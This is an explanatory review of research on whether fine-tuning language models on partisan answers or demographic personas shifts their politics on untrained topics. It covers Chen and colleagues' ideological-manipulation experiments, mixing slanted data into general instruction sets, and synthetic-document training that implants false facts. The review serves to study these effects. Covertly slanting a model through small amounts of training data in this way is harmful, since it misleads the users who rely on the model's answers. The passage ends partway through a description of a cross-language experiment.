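# Does fine-tuning a language model on values or demographic personas shift its politics broadly?

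## The question and the two accounts it tests

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, all in dry academic prose with a free-market slant. Afterwards the model also gave more right-leaning answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, although the training answers covered only economics.

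A change of this sort, on topics absent from the training data, is called spillover. It is not yet clear what causes it. The model may have learned a general priority, such as self-reliance, and applied it to new cases. Or it may have inferred what sort of person writes such economics and begun to answer as that person would. The difference matters in practice because a developer who trains a model to respect some value presumably wants the consequences of that value, but not the other opinions of people who tend to hold it.

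### What the training changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the probability of every possible next piece of text. Developers first fit the weights to an enormous body of writing and then train the model to behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a small, chosen dataset, often no more than a few hundred examples.

Most of the experiments use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the whole answer more probable, including its tone and vocabulary as well as its position. Data meant to teach a position therefore nearly always includes a voice too. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative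 to the other. If both answers have the same voice and differ only in their position, much of the effect of the voice should in principle cancel out.

Many researchers train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while keeping the original model fixed, which takes little compute. A common comparison is few-shot prompting, which means showing the model a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Anything a few examples can bring out must already have been among the model's associations.

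### Ideology as constraint

Testing whether a model's ideology has shifted requires a measurable definition of "ideology". The usual one goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, whose *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) described a belief system as a set of ideas held together by "constraint". In the static sense, constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other opinions from one of them. For example, someone who opposes the expansion of Social Security, the American public pension, probably also opposes nationalisation, federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes. Ideology in this sense is a pattern of positions across many political issues in which one position helps predict the others. If a model's answers move right on taxes but in no particular direction on other issues, its ideology has not shifted.

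Converse also described a dynamic sense of constraint, in which a change in one opinion requires changes in others. A fine-tuning experiment in effect tests for this, and political scientists have tested for it in people. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, gave about 7,700 respondents either one of four libertarian newspaper pieces (on transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care or Wall Street) or no piece, then asked everyone about all four subjects. The pieces moved opinion on their own subject by 0.42 standard deviations in one sample of the public, about 0.25 in another, and 0.22 in a sample of congressional staff, journalists and other political professionals. The average effect on the other subjects was never larger than 0.02, even among the professionals, whose opinions were more closely correlated than the public's.

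Reading one newspaper piece is a much weaker intervention than fine-tuning, which changes weights used for every topic, so spillover in a model need not be surprising. Still, the human result is a reason not to assume that correlated opinions share an underlying principle. Coppock and Green also make a formal argument that matters even more here. If an intervention changes opinion only on its target issue, they argue, then a common belief system did not carry the effect, but if it also changes opinion on other issues, several causal routes remain possible. Spillover in a language model therefore shows that the issues are connected without identifying the connection.

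Converse suggested three sources for the connection between political opinions. Among people who think a great deal about politics, a few "crowning postures", such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, bind many specific attitudes together. Most other people receive their opinions in packages, learning which ones go together but perhaps never why. For example, Converse expected most Americans to have picked up the idea that communists are atheists, but few to be able to explain the link. The third source is social position, since two opinions may occur together only because both suit the same group of people. Such combinations can change over time. In 1964 the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town right, though some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

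### Values and party loyalty

A value is a general priority, such as security or equality, that bears on many separate issues. The most widely used list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. He grouped benevolence and universalism as self-transcendence, and security, conformity and tradition as conservation. Goren, Schoen and colleagues (2016) argue in *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and U.S. Public Opinion* that these two groups guide opinion in every major policy area. Earlier research had found that separate sets of values guide opinion on welfare, cultural questions and foreign policy. The disagreement affects how far spillover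 should reach. If a value governs only economic questions, fine-tuning a model on it should not change the model's answers on abortion.

Moral foundations theory identifies five concerns that underlie moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) summarises research on people which found that American liberals base their moral judgments mostly on care and, to a lesser extent, fairness, while conservatives give all five concerns roughly equal weight. Researchers measure these weights with a 30-item questionnaire, which they can also give to a language model.

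Political scientists have argued for decades over whether values drive party loyalty or party loyalty drives values. Feldman (1988), in *Structure and Consistency in Public Opinion*, argued that core beliefs and values give public opinion its order. Feldman (1983), in *Report on Values in the 1983 Pilot Study*, had found good individual questions for measuring equality, economic individualism and free enterprise, but the scales were less reliable than he wanted. Goren (2005), in *Party Identification and Core Political Values*, followed the same American respondents through surveys in 1992, 1994 and 1996. Their party identification was more stable than their values, and it shaped their later views on equal opportunity, limited government and moral tolerance without being shaped by them. Evans and Neundorf found the reverse in British data from 1991 to 2007. Values on equality and free enterprise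 were more stable than partisanship and influenced it much more than it influenced them.

The most recent evidence, on a slightly different question, favours values. According to the summary in PoliSciData's *Values Shape Voter Policy Views as Much as Party Labels*, Arjun Vishwanath's 2025 article used six American panel surveys to track changes within individual voters. Shifts in traditionalist and egalitarian values predicted shifts in policy positions at least as well as party did, even on new issues, such as welfare reform in the 1990s, before party positions had fully formed. The question is probably not settled for people, and the answer may depend on country and period. In any case, a language model learns from what people wrote, and that text would look much the same whether a population's parties shaped its values or the reverse.

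### The value account and the persona account

According to the value account, training changes a model's general priorities, and its positions on untrained issues follow from them. This requires three things to be true. First, the model already has some representation of priorities and how they bear on particular issues. Second, narrow training changes the weight of a priority, not just the trained answers. Third, the model's answers on other issues depend on that weight. If all three are true, spillover should be largest on the issues where the value applies most directly, and it should barely affect matters of taste. The model should also move toward the positions the value supports, even when those positions belong to different parties.

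The last premise may not hold neatly. Abdulhai and colleagues prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to prioritize one moral foundation and then asked it to donate to Save the Children. It gave 39% less when prompted to prioritize care, which includes avoiding harm, than when prompted to prioritize loyalty. That is not what a priority on care would suggest. This result comes from prompting an old model, and fine-tuning might work differently.

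The persona account starts from the fact that a model learns from text by many kinds of people, and that guessing who is writing helps it predict what comes next. A persona is the kind of speaker whose views and manner the model reproduces. A demographic persona is based on group membership, such as age, region, sex or nationality. Researchers often evoke one by prompt alone. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a large body of work that puts a person's demographic profile into the prompt and compares the model's answers with those of real respondents. On the persona account, fine-tuning changes which speaker the model imitates, and the model takes on that speaker's typical opinions. Spillover should then follow the group's habits, even where no principle links them, and should include tastes and turns of phrase.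 Identity cues should be enough to cause it without any political content. Graham and colleagues attribute their own results partly to persona, based on a qualitative look at the outputs.

In most experiments the two accounts predict the same thing, because values, demographics and party go together in the text from which models learn. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, found that training a model on right-leaning answers about immigration also moved it to the right on guns. Either a stronger priority on security and self-reliance or the imitation of an American conservative could produce that shift. Text seldom separates a value from the kind of person who holds it. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, worked with news articles and manifestos labelled for a finer, 19-value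 version of Schwartz's list, and about half of the sentences carried no value label. Where a value is present, it is often implicit, as when a claim about migration conveys a concern for security. A model would have to learn such a value largely from the positions that express it, and those positions come from recognisable kinds of people.

Separating the two accounts requires a case where the typical speaker's view differs from what the principle implies. For example, suppose one copy of a model learns to affirm that government should leave individuals alone, and another learns to describe itself as a rural American churchgoer.

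| Training sentence | What carries over | Gun control | Legal cannabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Government should leave individuals alone" | the principle | oppose | support |
| "I am a rural churchgoer" | the speaker's typical opinions | oppose | oppose |

Both copies should oppose gun control, so the experimenter has to compare their answers on cannabis. Even if the first copy supported legal cannabis, the result would not be conclusive, because the model could be imitating a libertarian, who would give the same pair of answers. A better design would have the same churchgoer affirm the principle in one copy and reject it in another. If the answer on cannabis changed with the principle, that would considerably strengthen the value account. Vishwanath's use of new issues suggests another test, with policy questions too recent or too obscure for any group to have a typical opinion on them. The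 model could still derive a position from a value, but a persona would give it little to go on.

### Measuring a shift, and the third possibility

The basic measure is the same under either account:

shift on an untrained issue = score after training − score before training

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label each of a model's answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), then averaged the labels. The shift is the change in this average after training, and it can range from −2 to +2. In an invented example, a model whose answers are 60% left, 30% neutral and 10% right scores −0.5. If training changes those proportions to 20%, 20% and 60%, the score becomes +0.4, a shift of +0.9.

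Such a number can also arise when the model has acquired neither a value nor a persona and the training has merely disturbed it. Suppose a model scores −0.8 on some topic and training damages it until it answers at random. Its score rises to about zero, and the shift of +0.8 looks like a strong move to the right. This is a real hazard, because Chen and colleagues found a general leftward lean in all four of the models they examined before training. Neutral material may be enough to cause a shift: *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports changes in scores whatever the content of the fine-tuning. (The Political Compass Test is a 62-item questionnaire that places a respondent on an economic axis and a social axis.)

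The standard precaution is to train two copies of one model on matched data with opposite slants. If the right-slanted copy moves by +0.9 and the left-slanted copy by +0.3 (again, invented figures), their average, +0.6, is the shift common to both and is not caused by the slant. Half the difference between them, 0.3, is the effect of the slant in either direction. This separates the effect of the slant from disturbance, but it does not help to choose between values and personas, since under either account the effect would reverse when the slant reverses.

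In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from the coasts. Both copies moved away from the original model's political answers, but in similar ways and with no clear lean to left or right. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions at all, or may have become less coherent. Their answers were also spread over more of the rating scale than the original model's. Averages hide that spread, so readers cannot tell from mean shifts alone whether a model has settled on a new position or is guessing.

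## Partisan answers on one policy topic

Chen and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, introduced the design that several later studies build on. They trained a model on slanted answers about one policy topic and then questioned it about others. Their main models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's small open model Llama-2-7B, which are now several generations old. Graham and colleagues present their GPT-4.1 experiment as an extension of this design, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, use the same training data on newer models. Earlier, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the training of two older models on partisan news and Reddit posts about many subjects, and found mostly small shifts toward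 the text's political leaning.

### The training data

To test for spillover, Chen and colleagues needed politically slanted answers on one topic that touched on other topics as little as possible. They built a dataset called IdeoINST, with about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They started with multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each topic, they repeatedly gave GPT-4 five questions from the pool and had it write 20 more, discarding any worded too much like an existing one, until the pool had at least 1,000. Immigration began with only 37 survey questions, so GPT-4 wrote almost all of the questions on that topic.

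GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question, each under 100 words. It was instructed not to name the political leaning and to "subtly convey the principles and values typically associated with" that side. One question asks whether buying any firearm should require a licence. The left-leaning answer compares this to a driver's licence and appeals to public safety, while the right-leaning answer appeals to the Second Amendment and the rights of law-abiding citizens. An American annotator who knew politics well read 180 of the answers, judged 13% neutral, and agreed with the intended side on most of the rest.

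Some questions relate to more than one topic, so before training a model on one topic, the researchers had GPT-3.5 flag every question related to any of the other five and removed those questions from the training set. The training data still overlaps because they filtered only by question, and some answers bring in other topics. For example, one right-leaning answer about global warming includes a warning against harming businesses and jobs and a preference for market-based solutions over regulation, so a model trained on science may also learn some economics. The researchers did not filter the test questions, so a test on science can include a few questions that touch on race.

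Each model had twelve trained copies, one for each combination of topic and slant. Each copy received supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 question-answer pairs. Llama-2's training made three passes over the pairs in batches of 16, or fewer than 200 weight updates.

### What the score measures

A model's score on a topic is again the average of GPT-4's labels, from −1 (all answers left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). The researchers checked the labels against those of three human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was between 0.70 and 0.73, which is good for a judgment of this kind. In a separate comparison with one annotator, agreement was much weaker on neutral answers than on partisan ones.

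The prompt for collecting answers probably made the models look more partisan than they would be in ordinary use. It called for a response that reflected "a distinct political ideology" and aligned with a specific leaning, although neutral was an allowed choice. The score is best read as a model's leaning when it is prompted to take a side.

A model can also score near zero by giving left-leaning and right-leaning answers about equally often. Llama-2 scored −0.02 on immigration before fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues call this initial position relatively neutral. But only 2% of its answers were neutral, while half leaned left and 48% leaned right. Even slight pressure from fine-tuning could then change the average a lot, by making the model take one of those sides more often.

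### Reading the spillover matrix

The table below gives the shifts for the right-leaning copies of GPT-3.5, with a row for each training topic and a column for each test topic. The top row gives the model's scores before training. Bold figures are for the topic the copy was trained on.

| GPT-3.5 | Crime | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | −0.11 | −0.78 | −0.85 | −0.29 | −0.82 | −0.52 |
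| Trained right on crime | **+1.03** | +1.58 | +1.18 | +1.00 | +1.46 | +1.02 |
| Trained right on economy | +0.94 | **+1.72** | +1.29 | +1.07 | +1.52 | +0.86 |
| Trained right on gender | +0.93 | +1.53 | **+1.34** | +1.09 | +1.45 | +0.82 |
| Trained right on immigration | +0.75 | +1.40 | +1.24 | **+1.16** | +1.35 | +0.68 |
| Trained right on race | +0.94 | +1.62 | +1.30 | +1.07 | **+1.51** | +0.86 |
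| Trained right on science | +0.99 | +1.61 | +1.32 | +1.07 | +1.46 | **+0.94** |

The score of the copy trained on race and tested on science rose by 0.86, from −0.52 to +0.34. Left-leaning answers fell from 57% to 6% of the total and right-leaning answers rose from 5% to 41%, with the rest neutral. On this measure, the model ended up as far to the right on science as the IdeoINST answers that GPT-4 wrote to be right-leaning on that topic. Those answers also average only +0.34, because GPT-4 labelled nearly two thirds of them neutral.

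The other cells are similar. Averaged over the table, training on a different topic produced 92% of the shift that training on the topic itself produced. Training on crime even moved GPT-3.5 further on science than training on science did. In Coppock and Green's newspaper experiments, by contrast, people's opinions on other issues hardly moved.

Llama-2 gave a less uniform result:

| Llama-2-7B | Crime | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
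|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | −0.06 | −0.66 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Trained right on crime | **+0.92** | +0.93 | +0.44 | 0.00 | +0.81 | +0.01 |
| Trained right on economy | +0.54 | **+1.54** | +0.86 | +0.22 | +1.22 | +0.27 |
| Trained right on gender | +0.23 | +1.25 | **+1.12** | +0.24 | +1.16 | +0.09 |
| Trained right on immigration | −0.20 | +0.48 | +0.70 | **+0.90** | +0.64 | −0.06 |
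| Trained right on race | +0.45 | +1.34 | +0.90 | +0.11 | **+1.34** | +0.16 |
| Trained right on science | +0.46 | +1.15 | +0.79 | +0.14 | +0.98 | **+0.34** |

Here, training on a different topic produced only about half the shift of training on the topic itself. The clearest exception to the general pattern is the copy trained on immigration, which moved 0.90 to the right on immigration but 0.20 to the left on crime. This is odd under either account, because a stronger priority on security should directly affect its answers on crime, and a typical conservative would certainly lean right on that topic.

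The proportions behind the average help explain this odd result. The share of left-leaning answers on crime stayed at 52%, while right-leaning answers fell from 46% to 27% and neutral ones rose from 2% to 21%. So this copy mostly became more neutral on crime and did not give more left-leaning answers. Training Llama-2 on left-leaning immigration answers instead moved it 0.51 to the left on crime. On average, the two copies moved about 0.35 to the left, and the slant of the training answers shifted each about 0.16 from that average in the expected direction. The slant on immigration therefore spilled over somewhat to crime, but a larger leftward side effect of training on immigration hid it.

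The same copy's results on other topics need similar caution. Its scores shifted by +0.48 on the economy, +0.70 on gender and +0.64 on race, ending at −0.18, −0.08 and −0.19. The model had lost most of its left lean without acquiring a right lean, and damage to the model could have caused much of that change. GPT-3.5 is better evidence of a move from left to right, since all of its right-trained copies finished well above zero on nearly every topic.

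### The limits of the scale

Training to the right appears to work much better than training to the left. On economics, Llama-2 moved by +1.54 after right-leaning economics answers and by only −0.34 after left-leaning ones. But it had started at −0.66, and no score can go below −1. A shift of −0.34 was the largest one possible. This is a floor effect, and a simple way to allow for it is to divide each shift by the room available:

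share of room used = size of shift ÷ distance from starting score to the limit

Training on partisan answers about race shifted Llama-2's score on the economy by −0.28 to the left and +1.34 to the right. These shifts were nearly equal relative to the room the score had to move, which was 0.34 to the left and 1.66 to the right. They covered 82% and 81% of that room, respectively.

The asymmetry also shrinks on topics where a model started near the middle. GPT-3.5 started at −0.11 on crime, and training on other topics moved its position on crime left by 0.68 to 0.82 or right by 0.75 to 0.99. Llama-2 started almost exactly at zero on immigration, and there the asymmetry reversed. Training on other topics moved it left by 0.72 to 0.80 and right by no more than 0.24.

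The floor does not fully explain the asymmetry. On science, GPT-3.5 could have moved 0.48 to the left, but left-leaning training on race moved it only about a fifth of that distance, while right-leaning training moved it more than half of the distance available to the right. Still, the matrix gives little support for the general claim that models learn right-wing positions more easily.

The floor also distorts the comparison between copies trained on opposing answers. For Llama-2 trained and tested on economics, the two shifts average +0.60, which would normally suggest that something about the training pushes every copy to the right. Here the average is positive because the copies ended near opposite ends of the scale, at −1.00 and +0.88, after starting much closer to −1.00.

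Fine-tuning probably did disturb the answers of Mistral-7B, another small open model, which Chen and colleagues tested on three of the training topics. After training on left-leaning answers about crime, its score on gender moved 0.30 to the *right*. The slant of the training cannot explain a move in the opposite direction, but the score had started at −0.95, so almost any change in the model's answers would have moved it right.

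Chen and colleagues also suggest that larger models are easier to manipulate, since GPT-3.5 shifted more than the smaller models. But these models differ in many ways besides size. Only two, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, shared the same training data, and they report that the larger one shifted less, particularly to the left, where it had less room to move.

### Style or position

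GPT-4 wrote most of the questions, all of the training answers and all of the labels in the matrix. Chen and colleagues therefore raise the objection that the trained models may have learned phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan on any topic, while their positions on untrained topics changed much less. Words like "heritage" or "systemic" could lead GPT-4 to apply the same label to answers with quite different content.

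In reply, they changed both the questions and the scoring. They gave the trained models the Political Compass Test, whose questions people wrote, and scored the answers in two ways. The first was the test's own formula, which depends on whether an answer agrees or disagrees with each statement. The second was the left-right scoring from the main experiment, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as judge instead of GPT-4. They chose Claude over Llama-2-70B because it agreed with GPT-4 less often (a kappa of 0.68 against 0.82).

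With the test's own formula, left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right, whatever the training topic. Claude's labels gave the same directions, although the sizes varied:

| Shift on the Political Compass Test, judged by Claude | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After left-leaning training | −0.52 to −0.71 | −0.35 to −0.65 |
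| After right-leaning training | +0.03 to +0.34 | +0.63 to +0.89 |

For GPT-3.5 this is a fairly good answer to the objection. A statement that a model used to reject and now accepts is a change of position, whatever the wording. For Llama-2 the answer is weaker on the right-leaning side, where five of the six copies moved by 0.16 or less. There is also a gap in the check. The Political Compass Test mixes economic and social questions, and Chen and colleagues report one overall result for each copy, so a model trained on economics gets credit for its answers about economics. The test makes it less likely that GPT-4's taste in phrases created the shifts, but it measures spillover less cleanly than the matrix does. (Critics also object to the test's unclear scoring and vague statements.)

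Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) argue in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* that a simple left-right division, combined with prompts that openly ask for an ideology, often leads models to mimic political views superficially, with little grasp of the underlying principles. They place Chen and colleagues' study among those with both features. Even the university's news article, *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* (Blumenthal, 2024), describes the models as learning to "mimic the talking points of ideological partisans", which is close to the persona account. The change of test and judge counts against the idea that only the style changed. It doesn't rule out imitation, because a model imitating a partisan would adopt the partisan's positions as well as the style and so pass both checks.

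### How little slanted data is enough

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on 100, 500 or about 1,000 slanted examples, all about gender and sexuality, and measured its scores on the economy, race and immigration.

A hundred left-leaning examples brought the scores on the economy and race close to −1, after which more examples could add almost nothing. The immigration score fell from near zero to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning examples clearly shifted the scores on the economy and race to the right, and further examples continued the shift at a decreasing rate. The first hundred right-leaning examples had almost no effect on the immigration score, which rose only slowly as more were added.

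A model is unlikely to learn what left-wing people think about taxes from a hundred short answers about gender. It must have learned this earlier, and fine-tuning made it more likely to use that information. This is evidence against any explanation in which fine-tuning builds a new political outlook from the examples. It does not favour either of the two main accounts, because a general priority and a familiar type of speaker could both have been in the model before fine-tuning.

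In another experiment, the researchers mixed the 1,000 slanted examples into Alpaca, a general set of 52,000 instructions and answers. Only about one example in 50 was then slanted, yet the scores on other topics still shifted substantially. The ratio makes this result look a little more alarming than it is, because the model saw as many slanted examples as before. The experiment shows that a large amount of ordinary material does not eliminate the effect of a thousand slanted examples, but not whether twenty slanted examples among a thousand would have the same effect. Training on Alpaca alone also moved the model to the left, so the fair baseline for the mixed copies is a copy trained only on Alpaca, not the original model.

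### One factor and two explanations

The rows of the GPT-3.5 table look alike. Whatever the training topic, the model's answers shifted most on the economy and race, and less on crime, immigration and science. The copies trained on the economy and on race never differ by more than 0.10 in any column. The model's starting position on the test topic is a better predictor of the shift than the topic it was trained on.

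This suggests that most of the spillover came from one left-right factor, at least in GPT-3.5. The right-leaning answers on guns appeal to constitutional rights, those on immigration to security and the rule of law, and those on affirmative action to individual merit. If the model had learned these as separate priorities, each affecting its own range of issues, the table's rows should differ more than they do. A very general conservative priority and imitation of an American conservative would both fit the table.

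The scoring could, however, hide differences between the rows. It places every answer on a single left-right scale, so a libertarian answer and a traditionalist answer both count as +1. Suppose training on guns shifted GPT-3.5's answers toward suspicion of the state, while training on immigration shifted them toward respect for authority. The two copies would answer many questions differently and still have similar scores.

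The training data can't separate the two accounts either. GPT-4 was instructed to express the values typical of one political side, so every answer contains both a principle and the position a partisan usually draws from it.

GPT-3.5's shift on immigration after training on economics comes closer to a real test of the persona account. The right-leaning economic answers in IdeoINST argue for free enterprise, low taxes and less dependence on the state. Applied consistently, a free-market principle would favour letting employers hire workers from abroad, but American conservatives now mostly want tighter limits on immigration. After training on these answers, GPT-3.5 moved 1.07 to the right on immigration, ending at +0.78. This shift is towards the conservative position rather than the one the free-market principle implies, as the persona account predicts.

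This is only moderate evidence, because the economic answers may also have conveyed self-reliance or respect for rules, and either could support a stricter immigration policy. GPT-4 may also have labelled some market-friendly answers about immigration as right-leaning. Checking this would require comparing the economics-trained copy's answers to particular questions, such as those on work visas, with its answers on the border, but Chen and colleagues published only the proportions of left, neutral and right answers for each topic.

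## How far partisan training spreads: tasks and languages

Chen and colleagues scored only their models' answers to opinion questions. Much of the work people give language models calls for no opinion, such as summarising a report or comparing job applicants, and a model could move to the right on taxes without doing this work differently. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a test of whether partisan training changes such work. The researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then gave them direct political questions, questions about their broader worldview, and a task that measures gender bias.

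The ideological shift was smaller for questions further in meaning from the subject of the training conversations, but the training still affected the gender-bias task. Only the study's abstract appears to be public, and it omits the models' names, sample sizes and effect sizes. It is therefore unknown how steeply the shift declined or in which direction each slant moved the gender-bias results.

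Gender is also a topic where an effect is fairly easy to find, because American liberals and conservatives disagree strongly about it and it was one of Chen and colleagues' six topics. A change in how a model proofreads a letter or plans a journey would be better evidence that partisan training affects ordinary tasks.

### Stated beliefs and implanted facts

In a second experiment, the workshop researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all present some claim as fact. The documents covered factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour on downstream tasks. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts.

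The contrast may be due to format as much as content. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of fine-tuning on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that models generalise new knowledge much better from questions and answers than from articles. In the workshop study, the opinions came in conversations and the facts in documents, so either difference could explain the result. Swapping the formats would show which difference matters.

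Even if the contrast is real, both accounts can explain it. On the value account, the documents taught the model facts without the values that would make it act on them. For example, a model that has learned that factory farming causes great suffering has no reason to change its recipes unless it gives some weight to animal suffering. On the persona account, a conversation teaches the model to speak as someone with certain opinions, whereas almost anyone could have written a document.

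Implanted facts sometimes spread further. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong forum post, reports tests on two small models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but control beliefs that should have stayed the same also changed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, control beliefs mostly stayed the same, but the false fact did not always spread to related beliefs. Wide spillover in a small model may therefore be partly due to a lack of precision, which is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7B.

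Stated opinions can also shift more than behaviour when a model's weights stay fixed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), the stated beliefs of assistants that read partisan material in depth shifted toward the material's side, more strongly and consistently than their behaviour did.

### Belief or mimicry

In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* (2025), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos asked whether models trained on a political position adopt its beliefs or only imitate them. They trained models on five American positions (progressive left, left, centre, right and conservative right) and tested them with political questionnaires, a statement-ranking task and bills from Congress.

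Their main source was a collection of about 250,000 statements by 447 politicians on 65 topics. They scored each politician from 0 (left) to 1 (right) based on whose bills the politician had co-sponsored, then divided the scores into five groups. GPT-4o rewrote the statements in the first person, turning "Abolish the death penalty", for example, into a belief the speaker holds. After cleaning, each group had 2,093 to 6,843 question-answer pairs. The researchers also added Chen and colleagues' IdeoINST answers and exercises in ranking statements, filling gaps in party manifestos and identifying the subject of a bill.

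This training covered nearly every issue that the tests could raise, so the results provide little evidence about spillover to untrained topics. However, they can show whether a position learned in one kind of task appears in another.

The researchers compared three conditions for each of three small models, Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B:

- the original model, with a prompt that names the position
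- a trained copy, with no position named
- a trained copy, with the position named as well

The reasoning is that a model that only mimics a position needs the label to express it, while one that has absorbed the position should express it without the label, and adding the label should make little difference.

The questionnaire results fit the second description. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the gap between the progressive-left and centre versions grew from 2.4 points with the label alone to 7.4 after training. On a similar test with a scale from −100 to 100, the gap between the two extremes grew from 4.2 to 28.5. Naming the position to the trained copies added no reliable improvement. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that neutral training data can also shift scores on that test, so gaps between copies are better evidence here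 than any one copy's score.

The differences between copies on the same political side were much less clear. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the two left-wing copies differed by about 1 point and the two right-wing copies by about 1.9, and neither difference was statistically significant. A model that has learned only "left" or "right" could produce most of this pattern.

For the ranking test, each model put five statements on one issue in order of agreement. Paschalides and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which for five items reduces to

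ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 20

Swapping two neighbouring statements gives a correlation of 0.9, and reversing the whole order gives −1. For Phi-2, the correlation for the conservative-right position rose from 0.32 with the label alone to 0.63 after training. For Llama-3, some correlations rose and others fell. Training had included the same task with other statements, so an improvement is close to what one would expect if the training worked.

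### Voting on bills

The test on bills is more interesting, because the training had included bills only as texts to classify. Each model now had to decide whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills. The researchers then gave it a score on the same scale as the politicians:

| Score from co-sponsored bills | Progressive left | Left | Centre | Right | Conservative right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, label only | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
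| Phi-2, trained | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, label only | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, trained | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3, label only | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3, trained | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The label alone put all five positions in the right order for every model, so the models evidently associated political labels with particular kinds of legislation before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shrank the distance between the two extremes in all three models, from 0.76 to 0.53 in Llama-3.

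Training produced a modest gain on this test, much smaller than the change on the questionnaires. Paschalides and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models consistently did better. They measure success by the z-score, the distance between a model's score and the average for real politicians of that position, in standard deviations. They count a model as similar to the politicians if the z-score is between −1 and 1. By that rule, the models succeeded in 7 of 15 cases both with the label alone and after training. The average distance fell from 1.30 to 1.04 standard deviations because Mistral and Llama-3 came closer to the politicians, although Phi-2 moved further away.

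The comparison shows that the trained models express a position without a label, which rules out the simplest kind of mimicry, in which the position comes only from the prompt. It doesn't rule out the persona account, in which fine-tuning makes one speaker the default. On that account, a reminder of who is speaking should add little, which is what Paschalides and colleagues found. Their training data also fits the account, since it consisted largely of first-person statements by real politicians of one type.

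The prompts pose a further difficulty, because every training example began with a message telling the model that it was "an entity with a strong and unwavering political ideology" and had to answer only from its political views. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to earlier work on preferences. If researchers tell a model how to act, its behaviour may reflect skill at following instructions rather than its own preferences. A model trained to obey such a message may have learned to play a committed partisan on request.

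### From English to other Western languages

Partisan training could also shift a model's politics only in the language of the training text. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, trained two small multilingual models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5, on English text only and tested them in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

They had first compared the answers of models without partisan training across the five languages. Only 6 of the 15 models gave reasonably stable answers when the wording changed. These 6 showed few differences between languages, although surveys find that public opinion differs considerably between European countries. This similarity could mean that a model has one set of opinions that it expresses in every language, or that it has separate opinions for each language that happen to agree. Training a model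 only in English can distinguish the two, because if the opinions are separate, only the English ones should change.

Weeber and colleagues took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from party manifestos in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. They asked the model to agree or disagree with each statement and presented the two answer options in both orders, which made 20,000 examples. They then trained on these examples with direct preference optimization. For the left-slanted copy, the preferred answer was to agree with left-leaning statements and disagree with right-leaning ones, and for the right-slanted copy it was the reverse.

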